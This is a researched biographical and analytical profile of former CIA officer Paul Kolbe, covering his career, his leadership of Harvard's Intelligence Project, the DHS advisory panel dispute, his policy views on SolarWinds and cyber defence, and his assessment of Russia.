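# Paul Kolbe: the Harvard Intelligence Project and views on espionage, Russia and technology

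## Kolbe's career and the direction of the Intelligence Project

Paul Kolbe is a retired US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer. He spent 25 years in the agency's Directorate of Operations, which runs spies abroad, and then built an intelligence team at the oil company BP. From about 2019 to 2023 he directed the Intelligence Project at the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, a research centre within the Harvard Kennedy School. He has also written for general readers about hacking, Russia and what businesses can learn from intelligence agencies.

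### The CIA years

Kolbe was a CIA operations officer, also called a case officer. Operations officers recruit and handle foreign sources. They find people with access to information the US government wants, persuade them to help, and maintain the relationship in secret. The information they collect is human intelligence, which comes from people, chiefly recruited sources, rather than from intercepts or images. A chief of station heads the CIA's office in a foreign country and is responsible for its officers' operations there.

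The Cipher Brief, a national security news site that counts Kolbe among its experts, lists his postings as Russia, the Balkans, Indonesia, East Germany, Zimbabwe and Austria. *Paul Kolbe*, the Belfer Center's staff biography, lists his roles as a chief of station, chief of the Balkans Group and chief of the Central Eurasia Division. He belonged to the Senior Intelligence Service, the CIA's executive grade, and received the Intelligence Medal of Merit and the Distinguished Career Intelligence Medal.

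Neither biography dates Kolbe's postings or names the station he headed. The countries listed include East Germany, which ceased to exist in October 1990, so he was working for the CIA before then.

Kolbe's operations are not public, so an outsider cannot tell whom he recruited, what those sources reported, or how well the Central Eurasia Division did under him. His medals show only that the agency, his employer, thought well of him. His career does show long experience of Russia and eastern Europe, gained through people rather than intercepted communications. Neither biography mentions technical work on computer networks, which is relevant when assessing his views on hacking.

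### BP and the case for corporate intelligence

Kolbe was Director for Intelligence and Analysis at BP. Henriquez (2021), in *Paul R. Kolbe*, a profile for Security Magazine, wrote that his team covered geopolitical threats, strategic cyber threats and business intelligence. It warned of dangers and supported the company in crises, serving senior executives, business units around the world, security staff and lawyers. Kolbe told Henriquez that he was proud of taking the team beyond traditional security work, so that it also informed commercial decisions in places where the facts were unclear. The profile gives no examples or figures to support his account.

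Kolbe made the argument at greater length in "A CEO's Brief Guide to Intelligence", which The Cipher Brief published and which Henriquez listed among Kolbe's articles in September 2021. The guide defines intelligence as "the systematic collection and analysis of information in response to specific requirements", and the requirements are the most important part of that definition. Kolbe argues that chief executives already have more information than they can read, and that few ask for intelligence in the sense of an answer to a stated question, such as whether to enter a market, who a prospective partner really is, or when to evacuate staff.

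Kolbe blames the gap on three misunderstandings. Executives mistake large amounts of data for intelligence. They also confuse intelligence with espionage, although a proper corporate programme steals no secrets and taps no phones. Finally, they assume that intelligence is expensive because governments spend billions on it. He thinks a company can learn a lot from its own networks of contacts, social media and commercial satellite images.

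Kolbe recommends the intelligence cycle, the standard model that government agencies use to describe their work. The first step is to define the question and the decision that depends on it. Collectors then gather material on that question, and analysts compare the sources, check for bias and test assumptions. The result has to reach the right person in time, and that person's reaction leads to new questions. Kolbe calls the first step the most important, and attributes many intelligence failures to relying on a single source or missing a source's bias.

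Much of the rest is advice on buying intelligence. A company can hire one analyst, a large team or an outside firm, and Kolbe leans towards a small in-house team that brings in outside help when needed. He warns executives against hiring any firm that claims to be good at everything, since even the CIA and Britain's MI6 have gaps. Buyers should find out what kinds of people the firm's sources are, who writes the analysis (often, he says, young graduates with no experience of the region), whether the firm quietly subcontracts the work, and what legal and ethical standards it keeps.

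Kolbe's evidence is two stories. In one, an unnamed executive worked closely with a private intelligence firm and recovered millions of dollars that a partner had stolen abroad. In the other, General Douglas MacArthur refused to believe that China would enter the Korean War, despite mounting reports that Chinese troops had already crossed the border. Kolbe tells the MacArthur story as a warning about confirmation bias, the habit of accepting only what fits one's existing view. The story also shows a limit of his case, because MacArthur had the intelligence and rejected it. A company could likewise buy everything the guide recommends and still decide badly.

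Kolbe offers no figures for the "great return on investment" he promises. He also had a stake in the subject, since by 2021 he was a senior adviser to the Martin+Crumpton Group, a private consultancy. Still, the guide's advice on how to frame a question and vet a supplier is sensible and does not depend on the promised return.

### The Intelligence Project under Kolbe

Kolbe became director of the Intelligence Project after March 2019 and by the winter of 2019–20, most likely within 2019. The Belfer Center's press release announcing his appointment is undated. His predecessor, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer and former director of intelligence at the US Department of Energy, still held the post when the center advertised a seminar about a meeting of late March 2019. The center then welcomed Kolbe as the new director in *Paul Kolbe Heads Center's Intelligence Project* (2019), published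 in its newsletter for fall and winter 2019–20.

When Kolbe took over the Project, it already had its international fellowship, a standing dialogue with retired Russian officers, and a roster of former senior officials that included James Clapper, once Director of National Intelligence. According to Henriquez, the Project had three aims: to prepare intelligence officers for leadership, to teach policymakers the uses and limits of intelligence, and to enrich the education of Kennedy School students. When he took the job, Kolbe stressed the second aim, saying that policymakers should learn to use intelligence to shape their decisions, and the CEO guide makes the same argument about executives.

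The Recanati-Kaplan fellowship was the core of the Intelligence Project. Fellows are serving intelligence and national security officers from several countries who research and study at the Project, usually for an academic year. The director acts as their senior mentor. In its annual report, the Belfer Center (2021) counted 16 fellows that year, from seven countries and 12 intelligence agencies.

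The Intelligence Project taught students through the Intelligence Study Group, a weekly session that Kolbe led with the historian Calder Walton and the Harvard lecturer Michael Miner. Students studied the structure of the US intelligence agencies, historical cases, structured analysis and how intelligence informs decisions. Guests included former Directors of National Intelligence and officers who had briefed presidents. On the project's small staff, Walton was assistant director for research, Miner was an associate, and one coordinator ran the programme: Caitlin Chase until April 2021 and Maria Robson Morrow from November 2021.

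The Intelligence Project shared its research on how intelligence serves policy with the public mostly through events. One 2021 seminar was about the "delicate dance" between those who supply intelligence and those who use it. Others covered the Russian army, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Havana syndrome, the unexplained illness among American officials abroad. John Kerry, then the US climate envoy, headlined a day-long conference on climate change as a security problem, whose topics included what intelligence agencies should do to monitor it. A retrospective on the attacks of 11 September 2001 drew more than 1,000 people, in person or online. Its speakers included Clapper, the former acting CIA director Michael Morell and David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

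It is hard to say how much of this was new, but continuity is the safer reading. The Center promised at Kolbe's appointment that he would build on Mowatt-Larssen's work, and the fellowship and the Russian dialogue both continued. The likeliest sign of Kolbe's own background is the programme's attention to business, which included a seminar on supply chains in 2021 and company presentations the following year, though the annual report does not attribute this to anyone in particular.

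### The Elbe Group

The Elbe Group is an unofficial forum of retired senior US and Russian intelligence and military officers, named after the river where American and Soviet troops met in 1945. The Belfer Center credits Kevin Ryan, a retired US brigadier general, with founding it. Scripps News' *Top Ex-Spies and Generals from US & Russia Pause Work Together* traced its founding to a trip that Ryan and Mowatt-Larssen made to Moscow in 2009, when Mowatt-Larssen was still on Russia's terrorist watch list. They asked Anatoly Kulikov, a former Russian interior minister, whether the two sides could work together. The group began meeting in 2010, and in 2011 it produced a joint assessment that terrorists could acquire material for a nuclear weapon.

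The members had no authority to commit anyone to anything, but they were of three- and four-star rank and well connected at home, and their findings went to officials in both governments. In March 2019, at the last annual meeting before Kolbe's arrival, they agreed in Reykjavik on a long list of requests. The Belfer Center's *Elbe Group Provides Blueprint for Improved U.S.-Russia Relations* sets out the requests, which included that both governments preserve the core of the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, open talks at once on extending the treaty that capped long-range ones, and stop hostile use of the internet in each other's politics. The United States left the intermediate-range treaty in August 2019, but the two governments extended the long-range treaty in February 2021. It is unknown whether the group influenced either decision.

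Under Kolbe's directorship, the group met online in October 2021. The Belfer Center did not name the participants, but said the Russians were veterans of the Federal Security Service (FSB), military intelligence (the GRU) and the defence ministry, and the Americans were veterans of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Department of Defense. The agenda centred on strategic stability (the nuclear balance and the agreements that support it), nuclear terrorism and Afghanistan, where the Taliban had retaken Kabul two months earlier.

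That summary does not mention Ukraine, although Russia launched its full-scale invasion four months later. The group may have discussed Ukraine under strategic stability, but the one-line agenda is too brief to show whether it did. By contrast, Ryan wrote in *Elbe Group Joint Statement* that the crisis in Crimea hung over every discussion when the group met in Morocco in March 2014, and that officers who had known each other for four years could not agree on basic facts.

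According to Scripps News, the group had not met since the invasion began, and the American members told the Russians that they would not meet again until the war ended. The founders had intended the channel to stay open in bad times. Scripps News noted that these former officers might have been able to help end the war.

### Seminars on data and AI

During Kolbe's years the programme regularly covered data and, to a lesser extent, artificial intelligence. The 2021 list includes seminars on new data solutions for competing with China in science and technology and on securing supply chains "in the digital era", though the annual report does not name the speakers. In 2022 the Belfer Center advertised a discussion of commercially sourced intelligence with three veterans of the field, moderated by Robson Morrow. The three had argued in a Cipher Brief article that the US government risked falling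 behind its adversaries and needed a clear data strategy.

The political scientist Amy Zegart also came to discuss *Spies, Lies, and Algorithms*, her book on the history and future of American intelligence. According to the Belfer Center's announcement of the event, Zegart claims that the United States is losing its intelligence advantage as new technologies reach more actors. Walton moderated the discussion.

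The clearest example of AI in the Project's programme is an online seminar held in November 2022. Chung, Maciejak and Phan (2022) covered it for the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, in *Company Executives Discuss National Security, Artificial Intelligence at Belfer Center Seminar*. The seminar was about open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or commercially available material. Companies and research groups each presented a security problem they had tackled with such data. Kristin Wood, a fellow of the Project, led the session. According to the Belfer Center, she had spent 20 years at the CIA, finishing as deputy head of the technology group at its Open Source Center. The Belfer Center's agenda lists a presentation by Varun Vira on the work of the research organisation C4ADS, and one by another speaker on using AI and machine learning against illicit procurement networks,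 which buy parts for weapons programmes.

Kolbe and Robson Morrow shared five minutes of opening remarks on that agenda. Kolbe helped provide a platform for the speakers, who made their own arguments.

The same caution applies to the Project's later output. Gerald McMahon, a US government analyst, was a Recanati-Kaplan Fellow in 2023–24, after Kolbe had handed over. His paper, *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), examined whether analysts who use AI tools can still meet the US intelligence community's standards for analysis, and recommended amending those standards. Harvard Kennedy School's listing for *The Promise and Peril of AI and Intelligence Analysis*, a seminar the former CIA officer David Priess gave in October, shows that it also took place under the next director.

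*Mark Pascale Named Director of Intelligence Project* (Miner, 2023) announced on 5 May 2023 that Pascale would succeed Kolbe as director, starting in July. Like Kolbe, Pascale was a former CIA chief of station with private-sector experience. He had been a station chief three times and had lived in China, Russia and Syria for a total of 14 years. He came from Strider Technologies, a firm that helps companies guard against state-backed theft of intellectual property. The announcement already called Kolbe the former director, so he may have stepped down some weeks before Pascale arrived. Kolbe stayed on as a senior fellow.

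### The Homeland Intelligence Experts Group

In September 2023, Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, appointed Kolbe to the new Homeland Intelligence Experts Group. Its 17 members were to meet four times a year and advise the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis and its counterterrorism coordinator on terrorism, fentanyl, cross-border problems and emerging technology.

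Federal News Network's *DHS intelligence office to get outside help as Congress debates future authorities* reported that the office they were advising had already been criticized for overreaching, for instance by collecting information on journalists who covered unrest in Portland in 2020, and for playing down warnings before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A Senate bill would have barred most of the office's staff from collecting intelligence on Americans.

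Republicans objected to the panel within days. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Green, Pfluger Slam Mayorkas' Appointment of Clapper, Brennan* (2023) focused on Clapper, the former CIA director John Brennan and a former Justice Department official. A week later, the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Demands DHS Terminate New 'Intelligence Experts Group'* (2023) named Kolbe. Hawley objected to him because he, like Clapper and Brennan, had signed the October 2020 letter about Hunter Biden's laptop.

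On 6 November, America First Legal, a conservative legal group, and Richard Grenell, who had been acting Director of National Intelligence under President Trump, sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This 1972 law requires a federal agency that takes advice from an outside panel to establish the panel formally, file a charter, assign a federal officer to supervise it, give public notice of its meetings and open them to the public. The panel's membership must also be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. America First Legal's *Complaint* (2023) alleged that the department had done none of this.

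As evidence that the group lacked balance, the plaintiffs cited its members' political donations. Thirteen of the 17 members had given money to candidates since 2012, and 932 of their 945 contributions had gone to Democrats. The plaintiffs mentioned Kolbe in one sentence of the complaint, accusing him of having tried to discredit the laptop story, and gave no donation figure for him. In America First Legal's *Plaintiffs' Application for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), filed later that month, they asked the court to halt the group's work immediately.

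Ken Wainstein, the under secretary who ran the intelligence office, had argued for the panel on the day it launched, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. He said the panel was valuable because it put people like Gregory Nojeim, a civil liberties lawyer with whom he disagreed on many things, at the same table as Brennan and Clapper. He said he left its first meeting better informed because the members saw the issues so differently.

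Wainstein took balance to mean a range of opinion on surveillance and civil liberties, while the plaintiffs were counting party loyalty and attitudes to Trump's foreign policy. The panel probably did disagree fiercely about surveillance while having almost no members sympathetic to Trump. Donations are a crude measure of what an expert will say about fentanyl or cyber threats, but the law concerns points of view, and the department would have had some trouble defending the panel's balance in court.

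The parties settled on 2 May 2024, before the department had to answer the lawsuit. Under the terms in America First Legal's *Joint Notice and Stipulation of Dismissal* (2024), the department agreed to wind the group up within 30 days and hand over its agendas and minutes, with participants' identifying details removed. It did not admit breaking the law, and it reserved the right to create a new committee and exempt it from the open-meeting rules, a power that the Homeland Security Act gives the Secretary. Stephen Miller, then president of America First Legal, called the settlement an "unqualified legal victory" in a statement carried in National Review's *DHS Shuts Down Partisan 'Intelligence Experts' Panel after Lawsuit*. It was a victory in practice, since the panel closed, but no judge ruled on whether the panel had been unlawful.

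The minutes caused a second row when Fox News reported that a participant had said most of the domestic terrorism threat now seemed to come from supporters of the former president. The department had removed the names, so the minutes don't show whether Kolbe or another member made the remark.

Two weeks after the settlement, the department announced a replacement, the Homeland Intelligence Advisory Board. This time there was a formal notice in the Federal Register (2024), which the first group had lacked. Cooper (2024), in *New Board to Advise DHS Leadership on Homeland Intelligence Initiatives*, reported that the board would have up to 40 members and might include the Experts Group, which had 19 members by then. Green and Pfluger (2024), the two House chairmen, said the board seemed to be a rebranding and complained that Mayorkas had used the exemption. The department took more formal steps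 the second time, which suggests that the procedural half of the lawsuit had some merit.

Neither the notice nor Cooper's report named the new board's members, so it is unclear whether Kolbe joined it. If he did, he served only briefly, because the department's acting secretary ended every membership on its advisory committees on 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. A letter from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the decision "brash and shortsighted".

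## Cyber conflict: better defence before retaliation

Kolbe set out his views on hacking in three articles about the SolarWinds breach, published between December 2020 and April 2021 while he was running the Intelligence Project. Russian hackers had entered US government and company networks through a routine software update, and many politicians wanted to retaliate. Kolbe thought a limited response was fair but would change little, and that securing US networks was more urgent.

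### The SolarWinds compromise

Many organisations manage their computer networks with Orion, software made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Hackers hid malicious code in an Orion update, which customers installed because they trusted the supplier. In this kind of attack, called a supply-chain compromise, an intruder tampers with one supplier's software to get into many customers' systems at once. According to Russia Matters' *Debate* (2021), the introduction to a series of articles on a Harvard Kennedy School website, Reuters broke the news in December 2020, reporting that suspected Russian hackers had been monitoring email at federal agencies.

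Kolbe wrote in *US Response to SolarWinds Cyber Penetrations* (2021) that more than 18,000 customers installed the update, while Russia Matters put the number at nearly 18,000. The update gave the hackers a way into customers' systems, but they did not use it in every case. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials counted nine compromised federal agencies.

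On 5 January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration said the operation was probably Russian. On 15 April the Biden White House named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, as responsible in its *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021), and said that US intelligence agencies had high confidence in that judgement. Russia denied responsibility.

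### Why Kolbe put defence first

In his New York Times article *With Hacking, the United States Needs to Stop Playing the Victim*, Kolbe (2020) started from the fact that the United States runs the same kind of operations on a larger scale. He wrote that the CIA and the National Security Agency exist to break into foreign systems and steal secrets, and that they are very good at it. He also pointed to Cyber Command, the Pentagon's hacking force, and its doctrine of "defend forward", or acting inside foreign networks to disrupt attacks at their source. In 2018 Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind election disinformation in 2016. A year later it reportedly planted malware in Russian systems that could black out Moscow in a war.

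Outsiders cannot measure the scale of secret operations, but few dispute the general point. An opinion article for CNN, also written after the breach, called the United States "aggressively offensive" in cyberespionage and said it benefits from the lack of agreed rules. It is awkward for Washington to call an intrusion an act of war when its own agencies carry out intrusions all the time, though this does not show that retaliation fails.

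Kolbe bases his claim that retaliation fails on past results. In the March 2021 article, he wrote that Washington had tried all the usual penalties (expelling intelligence officers, indicting hackers, imposing sanctions and running similar operations against Russian systems) and that the intrusions had not slowed.

The same record also fits the opposite theory, that the penalties were too mild. Kello (2021) pointed out that President Obama promised firm penalties against North Korea but delivered weak sanctions, then answered Russia's 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee with a public rebuke, expulsions and narrow sanctions. James Lewis went further in *SolarWinds and the Three Rs*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He agreed with Kolbe that more sanctions were useless, but thought Moscow had expected punishment in 2016, received none that mattered, and decided it could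 act freely. In his view, only coercive responses were likely to change Russian and Chinese calculations. King, in *Potential U.S. Response to the SolarWinds Hack*, suggested that earlier deterrence had perhaps worked a little, because the Russians had kept their operation more contained than China's hack of Microsoft Exchange, an email system, which left flaws open for criminals to exploit.

Kolbe could fairly answer that nobody had specified a harsher penalty that would work without starting something worse. Still, his evidence supports only the claim that the penalties already tried did not work, not the stronger claim that no such penalty can.

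Kolbe made a stronger case that the United States was exposed. It relies on financial, commercial and government networks more than its adversaries do, he argued, and those networks are easy to get into. Cyberweapons are cheap and spread fast, so Russia, China, Iran and North Korea see them as a way to offset American military spending. In his March article, he explained why the defence was so poor. Separate agencies guard separate systems, companies hide their breaches and treat security as a cost, and the intelligence agencies look abroad, so nobody has a complete view. Government budgets favour offence, and the money that does go to defence mostly protects government systems, although private companies own most of the infrastructure.

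Kolbe supported this with a list of famous breaches, including those at Sony, the credit agency Equifax and the government's Office of Personnel Management. The list shows that American networks were weak, though not that they were weaker than other countries'. His conclusion does not depend on that comparison, because even a well-judged reprisal against Moscow leaves the same security holes open to China and to criminals. That would be a good reason to fix them even if Lewis were right about deterrence.

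### The four recommendations

Kolbe made four recommendations in the New York Times article. The first was that Americans accept that cyberconflict is permanent. He said they cannot end it by bringing troops home, and compared it to a disease that acts with intent and is unlikely to have a vaccine.

He then called for a national cyberdefence that relies less on barriers and more on monitoring what flows within and between networks. A firewall is little use against a malicious update from a trusted supplier, but monitoring can detect what the intruder does next, such as moving between machines or sending data somewhere unusual. Kolbe wanted the defence to resemble a territorial army defending many layers rather than the Maginot line, the French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

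Such a defence depends on private companies, and the March article proposed ways to make them take part. Kolbe wanted minimum federal security standards for software and devices, and expected manufacturers to complain as carmakers once did about safety rules. Firms that negligently sold insecure products would be liable in court. Federal rules would also require companies to report breaches, because an attack rarely has only one victim and an early report can warn the others.

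The third recommendation was to penetrate adversaries' most sensitive systems. Kolbe quoted a counterespionage saying, "only spies catch spies". He wrote that most foreign agents are discovered because another spy gives them away, rather than through surveillance or background checks. The equivalent for hacking would be a source inside the SVR, or secret access to its computers, that revealed an operation before the victims noticed it. This advice is the closest to Kolbe's old profession, but he gave no example of a hack that American spies had stopped this way. The SolarWinds hack ran for months before anyone exposed it, so whatever access the agencies had at the time was not enough.

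Finally, he favoured talking to adversaries about narrow limits. He doubted any country would keep to a comprehensive agreement or trust others to keep it. He suggested starting with nuclear command and control systems and the global financial infrastructure, which were the most dangerous targets, and said Washington would have to accept limits on its own conduct too.

Choosing those targets was sensible because it left out spying. *SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, argued that the United States, China and Russia have no shared interest in regulating espionage, and noted that Washington had again opposed new legal obligations in cyberspace. Rules for nuclear systems look more promising. A guest on a Lawfare podcast, who admitted having no access to secret intelligence, thought countries already treat nuclear command as off limits,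 a habit carried over from the Cold War. In June 2021, according to Russia Matters, a group of US, Russian and European officials and experts called for "cyber nuclear 'rules of the road'".

### Offence within a defensive strategy

Kolbe argued for "defence first" but also supported offensive action. He wanted deeper penetration of foreign systems, thought "a specific and carefully calibrated shot across the bow" was appropriate after SolarWinds, and ended the New York Times article by saying the country should "quietly bloody a few noses" when needed.

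Most of this is consistent if "first" means first in priority. Penetration can serve defence by giving warning. The shot across the bow had a modest purpose: Kolbe believed that Russia understands and respects reciprocity, but warned against expecting a reprisal to stop the hacking. He hoped that limiting the harm adversaries could do, while keeping the ability to hurt them, would eventually produce cyber deterrence, which means discouraging intrusions by making an adversary expect to lose more than it gains.

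Penetration conflicts with restraint, though. An American implant in a Russian military network might be meant to collect warnings or to shut the network down, and the Russians who find it cannot easily tell which. Kolbe made this point about intrusions in general in April 2021. If he is right, an adversary will see relentless penetration of its most sensitive systems as preparation for war, and even his narrow agreements will be harder to reach. He also complained that budgets favour offence, yet asked the offensive agencies to "ramp up" and did not say what should be given up.

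Defend forward has the same ambiguity. Kolbe cited the doctrine as proof that the United States was already in the fight, but did not discuss whether it worked. Brookings' *After the SolarWinds hack the Biden administration must address Russian cybersecurity threats* called the term ambiguous in practice and noted that the strategy had not prevented SolarWinds. One version of it suits a defensive strategy well, because it makes Russian tools less effective without planting anything in Russia. Jasper, in *The Right Response to SolarWinds*, described Cyber Command teams looking for Russian malware on the networks of allies such as Montenegro and then publishing the code so that everyone could block it.

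### The replies from Borghard and Lieven

Russia Matters invited two replies to Kolbe's March article. Erica Borghard, then a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought Kolbe was right to doubt retaliation but "for the wrong reasons". *Punitive Response to SolarWinds Would Be Misplaced, But Cyber Deterrence Still Matters* (Borghard, 2021) argues that it is a mistake to try to deter espionage at all, because every state spies and deterrence is for conduct outside routine statecraft. The available evidence suggested that the hackers had taken data from a limited number of targets for national security purposes, and had not disrupted or damaged anything.

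She argued that deterrence largely seemed to be working against destructive attacks. Officials had warned for years of a "Cyber Pearl Harbor", but it had not happened, arguably because the United States could respond to one with any weapon it had. The hard cases lay in between, such as Iran's flooding of American banks' websites with traffic in 2012–13 and Russia's interference in the 2016 election.

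The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence, since an adversary may not have wanted to cause one. In his closing article, Russia Matters' *US SolarWinds Response Unlikely to Change Russia’s Behavior*, Kolbe accepted that there had been no catastrophe but said that sustained intrusions were wearing away America's advantages. He said American offensive power had not stopped China's long campaign against US economic and military strength, or Russia's cheap and profitable operations. Both writers can be right, because Borghard was describing the worst attacks and Kolbe the accumulation of lesser ones.

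Anatol Lieven, a professor at Georgetown University in Qatar, agreed that strengthening defences was much better than retaliating, but his *In the Wake of SolarWinds* (Lieven, 2021) showed more concern about American conduct. He argued that states copy what others do to them, and that few things had damaged hopes of a rules-based order more than the impression that Washington makes the rules and breaks them at will. His main example was Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme and that many attribute to the United States and Israel. He also warned that if Washington answered mere spying by setting off malware in Russia's power grid, Russia would be justified in turning to sabotage, and the two countries could escalate disastrously.

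Borghard and Kolbe both said that espionage cannot be deterred. Borghard argued from the principle that states accept spying, while Kolbe drew on experience and would still have fired a warning shot. The difference has little practical effect for SolarWinds but could matter later. Evidence that a tougher penalty had worked would undermine Kolbe's position, but Borghard could still object that such a penalty breaks the unwritten rules.

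They differed more on whether espionage can be told apart from attack. Borghard and Lieven both treated the distinction as essential, and Lieven blamed the loose phrase "cyber attack" for some dangerous talk of war. Kolbe replied that spying, preparing for battle and planting destructive tools all look the same from inside the network. An intruder who can read files can often delete them, which makes even a clear red line hard to enforce.

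Borghard said that a rule against supply-chain compromises would be meaningless unless Washington obeyed it too. Lieven wanted mutual restraint to cover sabotage and, to a degree, political influence operations as well. Kolbe agreed in principle, but wrote in April that the United States did not want to give up an advantage. He therefore thought agreed rules were unlikely soon and that the country should work on its defences in the meantime.

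### The American response of April 2021

The Biden administration responded on 15 April with several penalties that Kolbe had called ineffective. The White House expelled ten people from the Russian embassy and sanctioned six Russian technology companies that supported the intelligence services' hacking. It also barred US financial institutions from buying new rouble bonds directly from the Russian state. This went further than earlier sanctions, which had left over 80 per cent of Russia's government borrowing untouched. The package was also a response to election interference, and officials promised further measures that would remain "unseen".

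When a reporter asked why the United States was punishing espionage that it practised itself, a White House official gave three reasons: the breach was enormous, private victims had to pay for the clean-up, and a hacker can go from spying to disruption "at the blink of an eye", faster than any defender can react. The last reason supports Kolbe's doubts about a clean line between spying and attack. To improve defences, officials were also rushing encryption, stronger log-ins and better monitoring into the nine agencies, and planning security standards for software the government buys. Kolbe had asked for much the same, but for the private sector as well.

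Twelve days later Kolbe predicted that the penalties would have little effect on Russian hacking. The Kremlin had had time to prepare, would find ways round the sanctions and could use them to rally support at home. It would dismiss a proportionate covert operation as a routine consequence of hacking, while a massive one would risk escalation.

Four years later, Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) wrote in *A Tale of Two Typhoons* that it was unclear whether the response had deterred Moscow or Beijing from spying. Lonergan (formerly Borghard) had never expected espionage to be deterrable. Nobody outside government knows what the unseen measures were, or what Russia would have done without the penalties. Kolbe's forecast has held up so far, but mostly because nobody can show that the response had an effect.

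### Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon

Two Chinese hacking campaigns give a better test of his ideas. In one, Salt Typhoon, hackers broke into telephone and internet companies to spy. Gallagher (2026) reported in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that they had breached at least nine major American providers, including Verizon and AT&T, and had targeted Donald Trump's phone during the 2024 presidential campaign. In an August 2025 alert, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) and its partners described Chinese state hackers maintaining long-term access to networks across several continents, in activity that overlapped with Salt Typhoon.

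The telecoms case supports Kolbe's complaint about neglected defences. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecommunications, and the agency kept it from the public for four years. Gallagher quoted Senator Ron Wyden, who said that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks. Wyden may overestimate what Congress would have done and how much the report would have helped. One weakness it identified was in SS7, an old system that phone networks use to communicate with each other, but former officials said the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance and not to break in.

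T-Mobile did better. Its security staff spent months looking for suspicious activity inside the network, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). When they found the compromised system in a Washington state data centre, the security chief and three colleagues cut its cable. The company largely escaped a wider breach. This is the kind of monitoring Kolbe meant, and it worked here, though this is only one company's experience.

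Volt Typhoon is harder to stop that way. Since at least 2023 this group has broken into American infrastructure, and US officials believe it is preparing to disrupt services in a conflict over Taiwan. Zetter (2026) described its method in *Silent Train*, using research by the telecoms company Lumen. The hackers link compromised home routers and other devices into a chain, use it once to enter a single target, and then discard it. They often stay for only minutes or hours and erase their tracks before they leave. Monitoring can still catch them, but the defender has much less time and may find no evidence afterwards.

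Lonergan and Poznansky used the two campaigns to restate the case for separating espionage from attack. They classed Salt Typhoon as espionage, for which the remedy is better defence and counterintelligence. Most of the damage Volt Typhoon could do has not yet happened, so there is still time to deter it, chiefly by deterring a war with China. The distinction is useful for policy but has since become less clear. Mike Horka, who led Lumen's research, told Zetter that Volt Typhoon was also stealing military documents, and called its purpose a combination of espionage and preparation. That finding seems to strengthen Kolbe's doubts about telling the two apart.

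American countermeasures have not kept Chinese hackers out for long. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that Volt Typhoon had replaced what it lost. Jones (2026), citing court records in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, reported that in August 2026 the authorities disrupted another Chinese-backed operation that targeted the Department of Energy and power companies, among others. Such disruption is useful because the hackers lose time and equipment, but they can rebuild as long as their targets stay poorly defended.

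### The turn to offence in 2026

US policy has since moved away from several of Kolbe's proposals. The Biden administration's 2023 strategy favoured mandatory security requirements for critical infrastructure and more liability for makers of insecure software, both close to what he had asked for. The Trump administration's March 2026 strategy departs from both, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and puts more weight on offensive operations. Congress did pass a law on reporting breaches of critical infrastructure, but *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, by the British think tank BISI, warned that delays to that law and staff losses at CISA could weaken basic defences.

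Supporters of a harder line also feel that nobody has tried their approach. An article in The Cipher Brief in March 2026 said that Russia and China had repeatedly targeted American infrastructure "without a meaningful response". Lewis and Kello had said much the same five years earlier. The United States has therefore not fully tested either theory. It has punished attackers mildly and defended itself patchily, and both camps would have predicted roughly the intrusions that occurred from 2024 to 2026.

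### AI in attack and defence

Kolbe's three articles do not discuss artificial intelligence. Official policy treats it as a help to defenders, and the 2026 strategy calls for faster adoption of AI-enabled security tools on federal networks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026). Jasper gave a good technical reason for using such tools in 2021, arguing that machine learning could spot an intruder misusing legitimate software after a poisoned update, which is when the SolarWinds victims needed help. But he added that only organisations with large budgets could afford them. Attackers have AI as well, and SC Media has reported unidentified groups using it against critical infrastructure. These sources do not measure which side gains more. If good defensive tools are still expensive, AI probably favours defenders at large banks and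 federal agencies, but favours attackers when the target is a small water utility.

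## Russia: Putin's motives, negotiation and the 2020 letter

Kolbe backed Ukraine against Russia, but he also thought some American administrations had been wrong to marginalize Russia. He explained both views in an interview just before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Events since then have supported much of his reading of Vladimir Putin, but much less of his hope for a settlement. In October 2020 he signed a public letter about suspected Russian interference in the US election, and in 2025 President Trump named him in an order revoking the signers' security clearances.

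### Kolbe's view of Russia before the war

In late May 2021, a few weeks before President Biden met Putin, Kolbe discussed Russia with Daniel Hoffman, another retired CIA officer, in The Cipher Brief. Hoffman called Kolbe a mentor who had taught him to see the world through Putin's eyes, which Kolbe thought the United States did badly.

Kolbe began by rejecting what he called myths about Russia. He said its contest with the United States was not a new Cold War, because the two countries were not competing over ideology or economic systems. He also disputed that Russia was fragile, calling it "surprisingly resilient" despite its shrinking population. He saw Putin as more than a clever tactician, because Putin had pursued the same aims for 20 years and through five American administrations: to restore Russian power and weaken a world order dominated by one country. Kolbe added that many of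 those beneath Putin shared his outlook.

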